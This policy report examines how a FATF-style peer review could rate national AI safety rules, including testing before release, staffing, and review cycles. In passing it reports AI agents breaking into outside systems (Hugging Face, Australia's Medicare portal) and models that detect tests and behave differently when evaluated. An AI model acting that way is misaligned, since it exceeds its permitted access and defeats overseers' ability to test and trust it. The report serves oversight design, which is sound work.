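Diplomatic protection may not fully explain why Russia has not been listed. Its 2019 evaluation did not lead to ICRG review, so listing it now would require a separate case that its financial controls had become dangerous. Іванов (2026), in *Чому Росія випала з поля зору FATF*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, blames mistakes by Ukraine's financial intelligence agency. Іванов also reports that the June 2026 Plenary kept the existing restrictions on Russia but added none.

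FATF's decisions to suspend Russia and not to blacklist it suggest different answers to this question. The suspension was a response to a war, not to poor ratings, so Russia received a penalty that the ordinary procedure would not have produced. But Russia's size and its friends probably helped it avoid the black list, which would have been a signal to banks everywhere to take action. Western sanctions have done far more than FATF to cut Russia off from banks.

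### Russian diamonds

Russia mines about a third of the world's rough diamonds by volume, and the Russian state owns part of Alrosa, the country's dominant producer. In June 2022 Ukraine and several Western governments tried to put the war in Ukraine on the agenda of a Kimberley Process meeting in Botswana. Russia objected, backed by countries including Belarus and the Central African Republic, and the war stayed off the agenda. Russian stones have continued to receive Kimberley certificates.

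The Kimberley Process had suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after a rebel takeover. The contrast with Russia is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks, because the definition of conflict diamonds excludes violence by any government, an exclusion that had also helped Zimbabwe. Also, nobody was accusing Russia of exporting diamonds it could not have mined, as the Republic of Congo had done.

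Russia had an advantage because other participants had more to lose from a dispute with it. India's cutters, for instance, depended on Russian stones. The G7 therefore acted outside the Kimberley Process. It banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024 and extended the ban in March to Russian stones cut in other countries. Buyers in those markets now need to know where a stone was mined, which a Kimberley certificate for a mixed parcel may not show.

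### Would a listing hurt them as much?

The United States has never been grey-listed, so nobody can measure what it would do to the country. Evidence from other countries suggests that grey-listing hurts poorer ones more. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that capital inflows, relative to GDP, fell about twice as far in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones.

Nershi studied FATF's first blacklist by comparing each listed country with a weighted average of similar unlisted ones. Listing lowered GDP per person in a third of the countries in the sample. At the time, FATF had penalties ready for listed countries that ranged from warnings to full sanctions, so the result may overstate the economic harm from today's grey list.

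A bank can stop serving a small island without losing much business, but hardly any international bank can do without dollars. This lets the United States harm foreign banks in a way that no other government could harm a large American bank. Lin gives the example of Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that the US Treasury accused in 2005 of helping North Korea. The bank had few American customers, yet it lost its clients and partners almost overnight, and Chinese firms closed accounts with North Korean links.

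The United States can also walk away from a review more easily than most countries. In 2026 the Trump administration moved to leave GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, which reviews its members in much the same way as FATF, according to Ukrinform's *США опинились в компанії Росії та Білорусі*. The United States would lose more by leaving FATF because, as Zerden notes, FATF's lists let it put pressure on other countries without the political drawbacks of acting alone. Keeping the system credible may be a stronger reason for the United States to fix its ownership rules than fear of the grey list.

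## What a review of national AI safety rules would rate, and who could do it

No AI safety obligation binds every state as Security Council resolution 1373 does. A review body set up in December 2026 could check how governments apply their own AI laws, or whether they keep the promises in a joint declaration. It could not rate all governments against one standard, because they have not agreed on one.

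### What governments have promised so far

The European Union has some of the strongest powers over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and order them to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over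 lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the law covers models that escape while a company is testing them.

Most of these duties fall on companies, whereas a peer review examines governments. But the EU's AI Act also gives governments some duties that a reviewer could check. Member states, for example, had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, and only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

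In August 2026, a federal bill was under discussion in the United States and the White House was considering a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026). The next month, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. California, South Korea, Japan and China have passed AI laws, but the duties in them differ widely.

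The nearest thing to an international reporting system is the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. Companies describe how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. By late November 2026 its website listed 60 reports. Some were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and two were from a Korean preparatory school, but none were from a Chinese organisation. More than half had appeared since the start of October, after the OECD (2026) simplified the form to attract smaller firms. A reviewer could use the reports to decide what to ask, but they are weak evidence that anyone has reduced a risk.

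In November 2026 several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which relies on a Canadian statement, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. Neither list includes the United States or China.

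Signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

The Call would pose a further problem for a reviewer because it commits signatories to comply with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each country's authorities choose the standards, so a government could keep this promise by recognising very weak ones. FATF's criteria work because its members first agreed on what every country must do.

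In an earlier, more specific appeal in September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates supported the appeal, but the United States and China again did not.

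At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments still needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. His timetable is tight because the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, does not meet again until May 2027.

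### The proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to adapt FATF's method to AI, and it predates all of these declarations. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate the developers on its own territory, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and regulator met an agreed minimum.

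Certification would matter because participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. After a period of notice, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

This last condition is valuable because it would make enforcement automatic. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under the proposal, governments that wanted to spare a friendly state would have to act together to block the sanctions. FATF has no such rule for its grey list.

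Trager and colleagues borrowed from aviation and shipping as well as from FATF. Governments agree on safety rules through the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, and a country can turn away aircraft or ships that fall short. An airport official can see which country an aircraft comes from, but a customs officer inspecting a machine part cannot see whether an engineer abroad used an uncertified model to design it. Many people also use AI over the internet or download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so no physical goods cross a border. A similar ban for AI would be easier to apply to models than to everything companies make with them.

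The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence, on the grounds that arms control will be slower and harder. That was probably realistic in 2023, but it means a government could remove a risky project from review by giving it to the armed forces. A new agreement should at least require governments to declare when they have moved a civilian model into the exempt category.

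Automatic penalties would also make the decision to certify much more consequential. FATF members already lobby hardest over ratings that change a country's follow-up track. A single certification decision could close most export markets to a country's AI industry, so its allies would have a strong incentive to lobby for approval. Trager and colleagues recommended protections against political misuse and a board that included technical experts, civil society groups, and states both with and without frontier developers. If the board decided by consensus, one ally might be able to stop a country from losing its certificate.

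Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later no such organisation exists, though the September appeal shows that some leaders want to consider one. Trager and colleagues also suggested that a small group could start alone and expand, which now looks more practical.

Some later work focuses on checking companies directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These audits would complement certification of countries, because a national regulator could require them and reviewers could check whether the regulator had acted on the results.

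A commentary in UN Today is more sceptical. It calls verification "close to impossible" for a technology so hard to define and monitor, and argues instead for major powers to align their risk thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reports. This is a strong objection to a treaty that tries to detect every dangerous model in the world, but a weaker one to a review of whether a known regulator tested a known company's models.

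### A worked example: testing before release

Suppose a group of governments adopted this obligation:

*Each country shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction do not release a frontier model, or let it act on outside systems, until an independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities and the developer has reduced any risk above the agreed limit.*

The phrase about outside systems is there because, in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an AI agent unexpectedly carrying out such an operation by itself. A duty that applied only at public release might not cover an accident like this during a company's own testing.

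An assessor could break the obligation into seven criteria, each with a legal test and a practical one:

| Subject | What the law must do | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Define covered models in terms the regulator can update | Its register matches the models in use |
| **Timing** | Require tests before release or outside access | Test dates come before release dates |
| **Dangers** | Name the capabilities to test, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Tests are hard enough to reveal them |
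| **Access** | Entitle evaluators to the model and the company's own results | Evaluators got both in time to use them |
| **Power to stop** | Let the authority delay or prohibit release | It has used the power, or can show that it had no need to |
| **Repair** | Require fixes and a second test | Second tests show that the fixes held |
| **Incidents** | Require prompt reports, with penalties for hiding them | The authority heard from the company first |

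The country would then receive one rating for the law and another for results, as in a FATF evaluation. Reviewers could mark several criteria as not applicable for a country with no frontier developer. But that country should still have to show that it can find out about dangerous models running in its data centres and report incidents to other countries.

The EU would rate well on access because its AI Office can ask for a model's source code and appoint independent experts to examine it. The law is weaker on timing because a developer can release a new model without waiting for the Office to test it. The Office can evaluate a model when the company's documents are insufficient or a scientific panel raises an alert. On incident reporting, 高 reports that a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Even a good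 reporting rule would deserve a poor rating for results if the authority kept learning of incidents that way.

Britain shows that a country's results can be better than its law. Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. No British law at the time required OpenAI to submit the model. An assessor would have rated the law non-compliant with the draft obligation, but counted the fixes as some of the best available evidence of effectiveness. The legal rating would still be useful, because a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop when a test threatens an important launch.

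Now suppose that another country meets all seven legal criteria, but its evaluation office can test only four models a year. Developers submit 20, so the office tests four and approves the other 16 after reading the companies' own reports. An assessor should rate the country low on effectiveness because most models get no independent testing.

A flaw in the law can produce the same failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework for the United States that would make testing by the government's AI evaluation centre, CAISI, mandatory before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace. Under the criteria above, the rating for the law would also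 be lower because CAISI could not stop a release.

Completed tests can mislead too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model might therefore refuse a dangerous request in a test but carry it out in real use. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. It evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in getting that access, but the problem is real. An assessor who only counted completed tests would miss it, so the assessor should also ask how evaluators checked for this behaviour and whether problems appeared after release that the tests should have found.

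### When companies hold the evidence

A FATF assessor who doubts a government's figures can ask for court judgments and police files, which belong to the state. In AI, test results, accident records and details of safeguards mostly belong to a few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A national regulator may therefore never have seen the records that would show whether its rules work.

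Putting the burden of proof on governments would help here. If a government had to prove that developers test their models, it could not answer that the evidence is a trade secret. It would have to obtain the evidence or accept a low rating, which would give it a reason to pass a law like the EU's.

The reviewers would not always need to see everything the regulator sees. Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to deal with the companies partly because governments with leading labs fear that foreign inspectors would take their technology. They warned that special care would be needed to stop states from using a monitoring body to do this. The fear is reasonable, because someone who copied a frontier model's weights would have the model, and a description of its weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to misuse it.

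Reviewers could start with the regulator's register of models, its letters to companies and its reasons for approving each release. They could then choose a few models at random and read the full test files in a secure room, without taking copies. For one or two of these models, they could ask the national evaluator to repeat a test with questions the company had not seen, while they watched. This would show whether the regulator could do its job, and the foreign reviewers would not receive the model itself.

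Once a company has released a model, reviewers can also test it without the government's help. They can use the public version, or run the model themselves if the company has published its weights. This is the closest AI equivalent to weighing diamonds. If reviewers easily obtained dangerous help from a model that the regulator had approved, the government would have to explain why the regulator's tests had missed the problem. But reviewers cannot run this check on models that a company uses only internally.

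Methods for secure access are developing, though mainly for private evaluators. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) considers how evaluation companies and independent researchers could examine closed models, but leaves out government regulators. Officials from another state pose an additional risk, because their government may have a competing AI industry or an intelligence service that wants the information. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries. A review body therefore could not simply treat the audits that companies already buy as proof.

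Hiding names in a published report would achieve little because there are so few labs. If a country has two frontier developers and the report finds that "one developer" released a model before its tests were complete, their staff will know which company it was, and the press probably will too. The body should agree with governments beforehand that it will publish findings about the regulator's performance even when readers can identify the company. Technical details that would help an attacker can go in a closed annex.

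Governments would also have to share evidence with each other. A company may develop a model in California and sell access to it in Germany, Kenya and Japan. If only the American authorities see the test results, the other governments must trust those authorities or repeat the tests. The obligation could require the home government to send a summary of the results, and reports of any serious incidents, to the governments of countries where people use the model.

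### How many assessors would it take?

A review team would need a lawyer or regulator, someone who has inspected high-risk industries, and a security specialist. It would also need at least three people who can judge technical tests, ideally including one who knows biology and one who knows cyberattacks. That makes at least six people, as many as a large FATF team has.

A body that reviewed five countries a year would therefore need about 30 assessors, half of them technical. If each gave three months, as the regional body trained at Shenzhen asked of FATF assessors, the 15 technical experts would contribute just under four person-years of work. That is about a tenth of what the EU AI Office's 38-person safety team can do in a year. Several countries could manage that between them, even if the reviews took twice as long as FATF's.

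But governments have few such people and would be lending some of their best. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and the 38 in safety. The Commission proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. In answer to a parliamentary question, the Commission said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models than officials to supervise them.

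Britain's institute was larger. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, said it had over 150 staff by early 2025 when arguing that the EU should hire more people. An institute of that size could lend three evaluators for three months without stopping its own work, but a country with only five specialists probably could not lend any.

Governments' lower pay makes recruitment harder. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year, plus shares, which is more than most governments pay their ministers. In 2025 the AI Office had still not hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had attracted good people to more junior posts, including one from Google and one from Britain's institute. Hiring from Britain's institute helped the EU but left the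 number of experts working for governments unchanged.

People also move from government to industry. CEPA mentions someone who helped set up the British institute and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. An assessor who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be gentle with it and with the regulator that approved its models. An assessor who has just left a company may still own its shares. A new body could bar assessors from reviewing a country where their former employer develops its models, and make them sell any shares in AI developers. These rules would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. The body could still let some of them advise a team on technical questions if they declared their interests and had no part in the ratings.

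Security clearance would further narrow the choice of evaluators. A clearance is normally valid only with the government that granted it and others that have agreed to accept it. A British evaluator might get into an American lab fairly easily, while an equally skilled Brazilian or Chinese evaluator might wait a year for an answer. If only close allies could see the evidence, the review would not look impartial, because allies would be rating one another. The body should therefore keep the classified part of each review as small as possible and let every member of the team see the evidence that determines a rating.

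There are four obvious ways to supply the experts:

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Seconded officials** | Know how regulators work, and give every member a part in the reviews | Few technical experts to lend; loyalty to home governments |
| **Standing secretariat** | Can compare countries and build skills over many reviews | Expensive; must compete with company pay |
| **Shared expert pool** | Gives small countries access to rare skills | Members may all want the same few people |
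| **Accredited private evaluators** | Already test frontier models | Often depend on developers for work and access |

The AI body should rely on its secretariat more than FATF does. Perhaps ten permanent technical staff could take part in every review, design the tests and notice when one team was harsher than another. Seconded officials would judge the law and the regulator, and the body could require each member to contribute people or money, as FATF does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, could supply specialists. The governments behind the Paris Call already want the network to make test results easier to compare. The network could not provide a balanced pool alone, because Christoph does not name China among its members.

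Private evaluators are most useful for particular tests that the secretariat cannot run. The secretariat should choose and pay them, because an evaluator who depends on a developer for its next contract may hesitate to embarrass that developer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that in the United States, with only about five labs to assess, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

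### What could bind a state that leads in AI?

A grey list would work poorly against a country whose AI everyone else uses. A hospital or software company that depends on an American model cannot easily give it up just because the United States did badly in a review. Uppsala University (2026) describes a memo warning medium-sized economies that if they adopt foreign frontier AI, the state controlling it may later withhold the best versions, and if they refuse, they risk falling behind. A government in that position will hesitate to punish the country that supplies its AI.

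Leading states can also retaliate. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A ban on imports made with American AI would presumably provoke a much stronger response.

The chip controls in the certification proposal would also affect leading countries unequally. They could hurt a country that buys its best chips abroad but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and whose government would have to agree to the controls for them to have much effect.

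Penalties on companies are more promising. The EU can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from its large, rich market. Alphabet's maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. A review could make these powers more useful by showing regulators where to look. If it found that a leading state's evaluators were approving models without testing them, other members could require their own tests before allowing those models into their markets.

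The same arrangement could reward a good review. Members could agree to accept test results from any country with a high effectiveness rating, so that its companies tested each model once instead of separately in every market. The country would lose this privilege if its rating fell. Developers would then have a commercial reason to want a strict and competent regulator at home, much as banks in grey-listed countries have lobbied for stricter rules, according to Morse's research. Pressure from its largest companies might sway a government that ignored foreign criticism.

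This would work only if the other members could carry out the extra tests. A regulator with three evaluators could not credibly threaten to retest every American or Chinese model, and long delays would annoy its own citizens more than the developer. Members could share one testing centre that acts for all of them. Their combined market would also need to be large enough that a company would not choose to stay out of it.

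The memo from Uppsala suggests a longer route, in which medium-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models. If this succeeded, they could use those models instead of a leading state's when that state refused review. It would also be very expensive and add another frontier developer that needs checking.

Such a review would not cover models that a state builds for its own armed forces, and the United States and China still would not open their labs to each other's officials. Each still has a reason to want the other's companies tested, because an accident or a stolen model could harm both countries. They might accept reviewers from third countries who examined only the regulators, if both reviews took place at the same time and used the same criteria.

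## How often to review a technology that changes within months

FATF last evaluated the United Kingdom in 2018. Assessors plan to visit in June 2027, and FATF is due to adopt their report in 2028, ten years after the previous one, according to RUSI. Although fraud has surged to become the country's most common crime, most of the banks, courts and regulators will be familiar. If reviews of AI safety rules were also ten years apart, probably none of the models in use at one review would still be in use at the next.

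### The British timetable applied to AI

The table applies FATF's six-year cycle and three-year follow-up to Britain, assuming that the Plenary discusses the report in February 2028. The Plenary could hardly discuss it sooner, because FATF requires at least 29 weeks between the assessors' visit and the discussion.

| Date | Step | Larger AI releases since the visit |
|---|---|---|
| **1 November 2026** | FATF fixes the version of the standards it will apply | – |
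| **June 2027** | Assessors visit and stop counting new evidence | 0 |
| **February 2028** | Plenary discusses the report | 1 |
| **First half of 2031** | Britain reports on its progress | 7 or 8 |
| **June 2033** | Next visit, if FATF keeps to six years | 12 |

The last column assumes that a single company keeps up the pace OpenAI set between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November, GPT-4o in May 2024, o1-preview in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. These six releases span 29 months, or about one every six months. If only the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as a new generation, a six-year cycle misses two or three generations instead of 12 releases.

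Counting releases also treats small and large improvements alike. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measured the improvement itself. It looked at the length of software tasks that leading models could complete in half of their attempts, judging length by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. At that rate, the length would double between the British visit and the Plenary, and grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The six-year projection is unreliable because the trend could slow or speed up, but a finding about what a model could do in June 2027 might well be out of date before the Plenary discussed it.

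Publication adds a further delay. FATF adopted its report on Canada in June 2026 and published it in September.

### Which findings last

Much of what a reviewer would examine changes far more slowly than the models. Most of the legal criteria in the draft obligation on testing before release would still make sense in six years, although much of the evidence would be out of date.

| Subject | How long a finding stays useful |
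|---|---|
| **Results for a particular model** | Until the developer changes or replaces it |
| **Test questions and danger thresholds** | Months |
| **Number and skill of technical staff** | A year or two |
| **How incident reporting works in practice** | A year or two |
| **Legal powers to test, fine and stop a release** | Years, unless the law changes |
| **Independence of the regulator** | Years, unless the government interferes |

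These periods are estimates, but they suggest that one interval cannot suit every subject. A body that reviewed everything every six months would keep rereading unchanged statutes, while one that waited six years would be rating tests for models no longer in use.

Reviewers should rate how well a regulator keeps its tests current, and treat individual test results as evidence for that rating. They could ask when the regulator last replaced its questions on cyberattacks, who decided that the old ones had become too easy, and how long the change took, because the answers would still be useful after the next model came out.

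Subjects that usually change more slowly can also change suddenly. The United States spent years building its register of company owners, then exempted American companies from it in March 2025. A review body needs a way to respond to such a change before the next scheduled visit.

### FATF's rules for changes between reviews

Because FATF revises its standards while evaluations are under way, it judges each country by the version in force when the country's legal evidence is due. If FATF revised a standard in February 2027, the assessors visiting Britain four months later would still apply the old version. Experts would check Britain against the new version at its follow-up in 2031, even if Britain had received the top rating under the old one.

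The rule is fair to governments because they know what they have to prepare for. A four-year wait is tolerable for a new rule on company ownership, but far too long for a new test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

FATF has a faster method that would suit AI better. When its Plenary decides how to interpret a standard, the decision takes effect immediately and applies to all later reports, without reopening earlier ones. Members of an AI body could agree on a stable duty to test for dangerous capabilities, then use such decisions to settle what counts as an adequate test.

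FATF can also act when a country's compliance or results get worse. The Plenary may order a new technical rating if a country's compliance with one of the six core Recommendations falls to partially compliant or worse. For other Recommendations, it may ask the country to fix the problem during follow-up. If results have become much worse, it may require a report on the outcome concerned and then decide whether an expert should analyse it. FATF's examples of such setbacks include court rulings that weaken the police and the repeal of important laws.

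Company ownership is not among the six core Recommendations, so even this rule would not have led to a new rating when the United States created its exemption. The rule also depends on another delegation or the Secretariat noticing the change and on the Plenary choosing to act. An AI body could instead require governments to report within a month of removing a legal power that earned them a good rating. It could then mark the published rating as out of date while experts reviewed the change.

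### How aviation moved to continuous monitoring

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has already tried to replace a fixed audit cycle. It checks how well its 193 member states supervise airlines, airports and air traffic control. Compulsory audits began in 1999. In the 2005–2010 cycle, ICAO carried out about 40 a year, and every member had to host at least one.

ICAO Journal (2010) reports that by 2007 the governments in ICAO's Assembly had decided that six years between audits was too long. A fixed cycle also did not allow for differences between countries. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2010), some did not need such regular attention, while others needed more help, more often.

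Since January 2013 ICAO has used continuous monitoring. States enter information and plans for fixing faults on an online platform. ICAO combines this with accident records, traffic levels and reports from its regional offices to decide which states to examine. It can send a full audit team, send a smaller mission to check whether a state has fixed particular faults, or have experts review documents remotely. Each state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions on which ICAO finds it satisfactory. ICAO can update the score whenever it confirms that a state has fixed a fault.

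States' average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. States improved most at setting qualification requirements for technical staff and training those staff, where the average rose by almost 15 points. The average for resolving known safety problems rose by only two points. The report says the programme contributed to a fall in fatal accidents, but better technology and other safety measures also contributed, and the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to each.

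When ICAO audited states more than once, their scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. Some of the falls may reflect different audit questions, but a years-old score is still a poor guide to how a state is doing now.

*Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021) found that ICAO had last examined 34 per cent of states more than five years earlier, so many scores were that old. It had never audited another 3 per cent because of the security situation there. From 2016 to 2019, ICAO carried out only nine to 13 audits a year, along with a larger number of smaller checks, so for many states only the data entry was continuous.

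ICAO could not keep up with the data either. In June 2021 the platform held 36,407 open plans for fixing faults. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of them, and states had revised another 15,110 since ICAO assessed them. States said they had completed about 11,000. Regional offices told Jackson that governments became frustrated when ICAO took too long to confirm their work and raise their scores.

Money and staff were the main constraints. The monitoring office had 30 positions, six of them filled by experts on loan from states, and 70 people were waiting to finish their training as auditors. ICAO's regular budget included no money for maintaining the online platform, although the whole system depended on it.

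The scoring also gave governments a reason to prefer the lighter checks. A mission that checks only whether earlier problems have been fixed can raise a score or leave it unchanged, but an audit can lower it. An AI body that uses short checks should have reviewers retest a few points the country previously passed. It should also set a maximum interval between full reviews, as Jackson recommended for ICAO, and issue no more recommendations than its staff can follow up.

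### Annual returns, single-theme reviews and new criteria

Annual data returns would show changes that a visit every six years would miss. A regulator could report how many models its rules covered, how many of those it had tested before release, how many technical posts were vacant, and how long developers took to report incidents. A return with ten figures that someone checks would be more useful than one with 100 that nobody reads. Reviewers could pick one figure from each return at random and ask for the records behind it.

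**Reviews of a single theme** examine one subject in every member country at about the same time. An AI body might cover incident reporting one year and the testing of cyber capabilities the next. Governments would answer the same questions about the same generation of models, so their results would be fairer to compare than those of countries reviewed five years apart.

Single-theme reviews also need fewer kinds of specialist at once. ICAO had only nine qualified auditors for accident investigation in 2021, so it often left that subject out of its audits. One state complained that it would get no credit for its progress. But single-theme reviews let governments prepare for the theme and neglect everything else, so the reviewing body should not announce its themes years in advance.

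Updating the criteria between rounds keeps states from earning good ratings with outdated tests. ICAO published new audit questions at the end of 2024 and began using them in July 2025, to give states more than eight months to prepare. For AI, the secretariat could revise a technical annex every six months and give regulators three months to adopt each revision, while the legal criteria stayed the same for the whole round. Reviewers would have to state in each report which version they used.

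Criteria tend to accumulate, so every update should also remove some. In ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, a group of experts recommended revising the audit questions partly to reduce the administrative burden on states and ICAO.

Shorter review cycles are the simplest remedy, but a clumsy one. In Britain's evaluation, 15 months would pass between the deadline for its legal evidence and the Plenary. On a two-year cycle, Britain would then have only nine months before the next deadline, too little time to pass a law or build a testing team.

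### Testing a trigger on the Medicare breach

A review body could also start an inquiry after any serious incident, but a 2026 case from Australia shows how hard it would be to do so promptly.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released to parliament.

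| Period | Days | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June to 12 August** | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| **12 August to 10 September** | 29 | OpenAI had not told Australia |
| **10 to 19 September** | 9 | The warning had not reached the prime minister's office |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but may have found it somewhat earlier. It then emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

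If a review body had promised to open an inquiry within two weeks of a member government's leaders learning about an incident, it would have started by 3 October, 106 days after the breach. If developers had also been required to notify the affected government within three days of discovery, and the warning had gone straight to the right people, the inquiry could have started by 29 August, five weeks sooner but still 71 days after the breach.

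No trigger could have removed the first 54 days, because nobody outside OpenAI could report what OpenAI had not noticed. Only better monitoring of the agent could have removed them. The reviewers should therefore ask whether the developer's home regulator requires companies to check what their agents do during internal runs, and how soon they must check. They should also ask the affected government why an urgent warning went to a general inbox, and whether it has since given developers a contact who answers at night.

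Unauthorised access to an outside system would be a better threshold for an inquiry than proof of serious harm, because investigators can often establish access before they know what damage followed. OpenAI told Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, so a rule that required proof of serious harm might have excluded the case.

Triggering a review after each incident could also discourage reporting if every honest report led to a long investigation. A prompt report should normally lead to written questions and a few interviews, with a full visit only when someone has concealed an incident or reported it late. The review body should also accept evidence from affected companies, researchers and other governments, so that a regulator cannot prevent an inquiry by staying silent.

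The release of a new model is a poor trigger for a review visit. If five leading labs each made two large releases a year, reviewers would have to make ten visits a year even if nothing had gone wrong. It would be enough for the regulator to send reviewers a summary of its tests for each release, which they could use to choose releases for closer study.

### How much assessor time each remedy would take

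The estimates below are for a body with 20 member countries. The figures for full reviews assume six assessors working three months each, as in a large FATF evaluation. The other figures are rough assumptions that a new body would need to test.

| Remedy | Work in a year | Assessor-months a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Full review every six years** | Three or four countries | 60 |
| **Full review every two years** | Ten countries | 180 |
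| **Annual data returns** | Half a month for each of 20 countries | 10 |
| **Single-theme review** | One month for each of 20 countries | 20 |
| **Incident inquiries** | Four, with three people for a month each | 12 |
| **New criteria** | Six experts for a month | 6 |

A six-year cycle combined with all four lighter remedies would take 108 assessor-months a year, or nine people working full time. This combination would need 60 per cent of the assessor time of a two-year cycle and would let reviewers respond to an incident within weeks. The secretariat would also need time for its own work, including maintaining any shared database, which the body should fund from its regular budget from the start.

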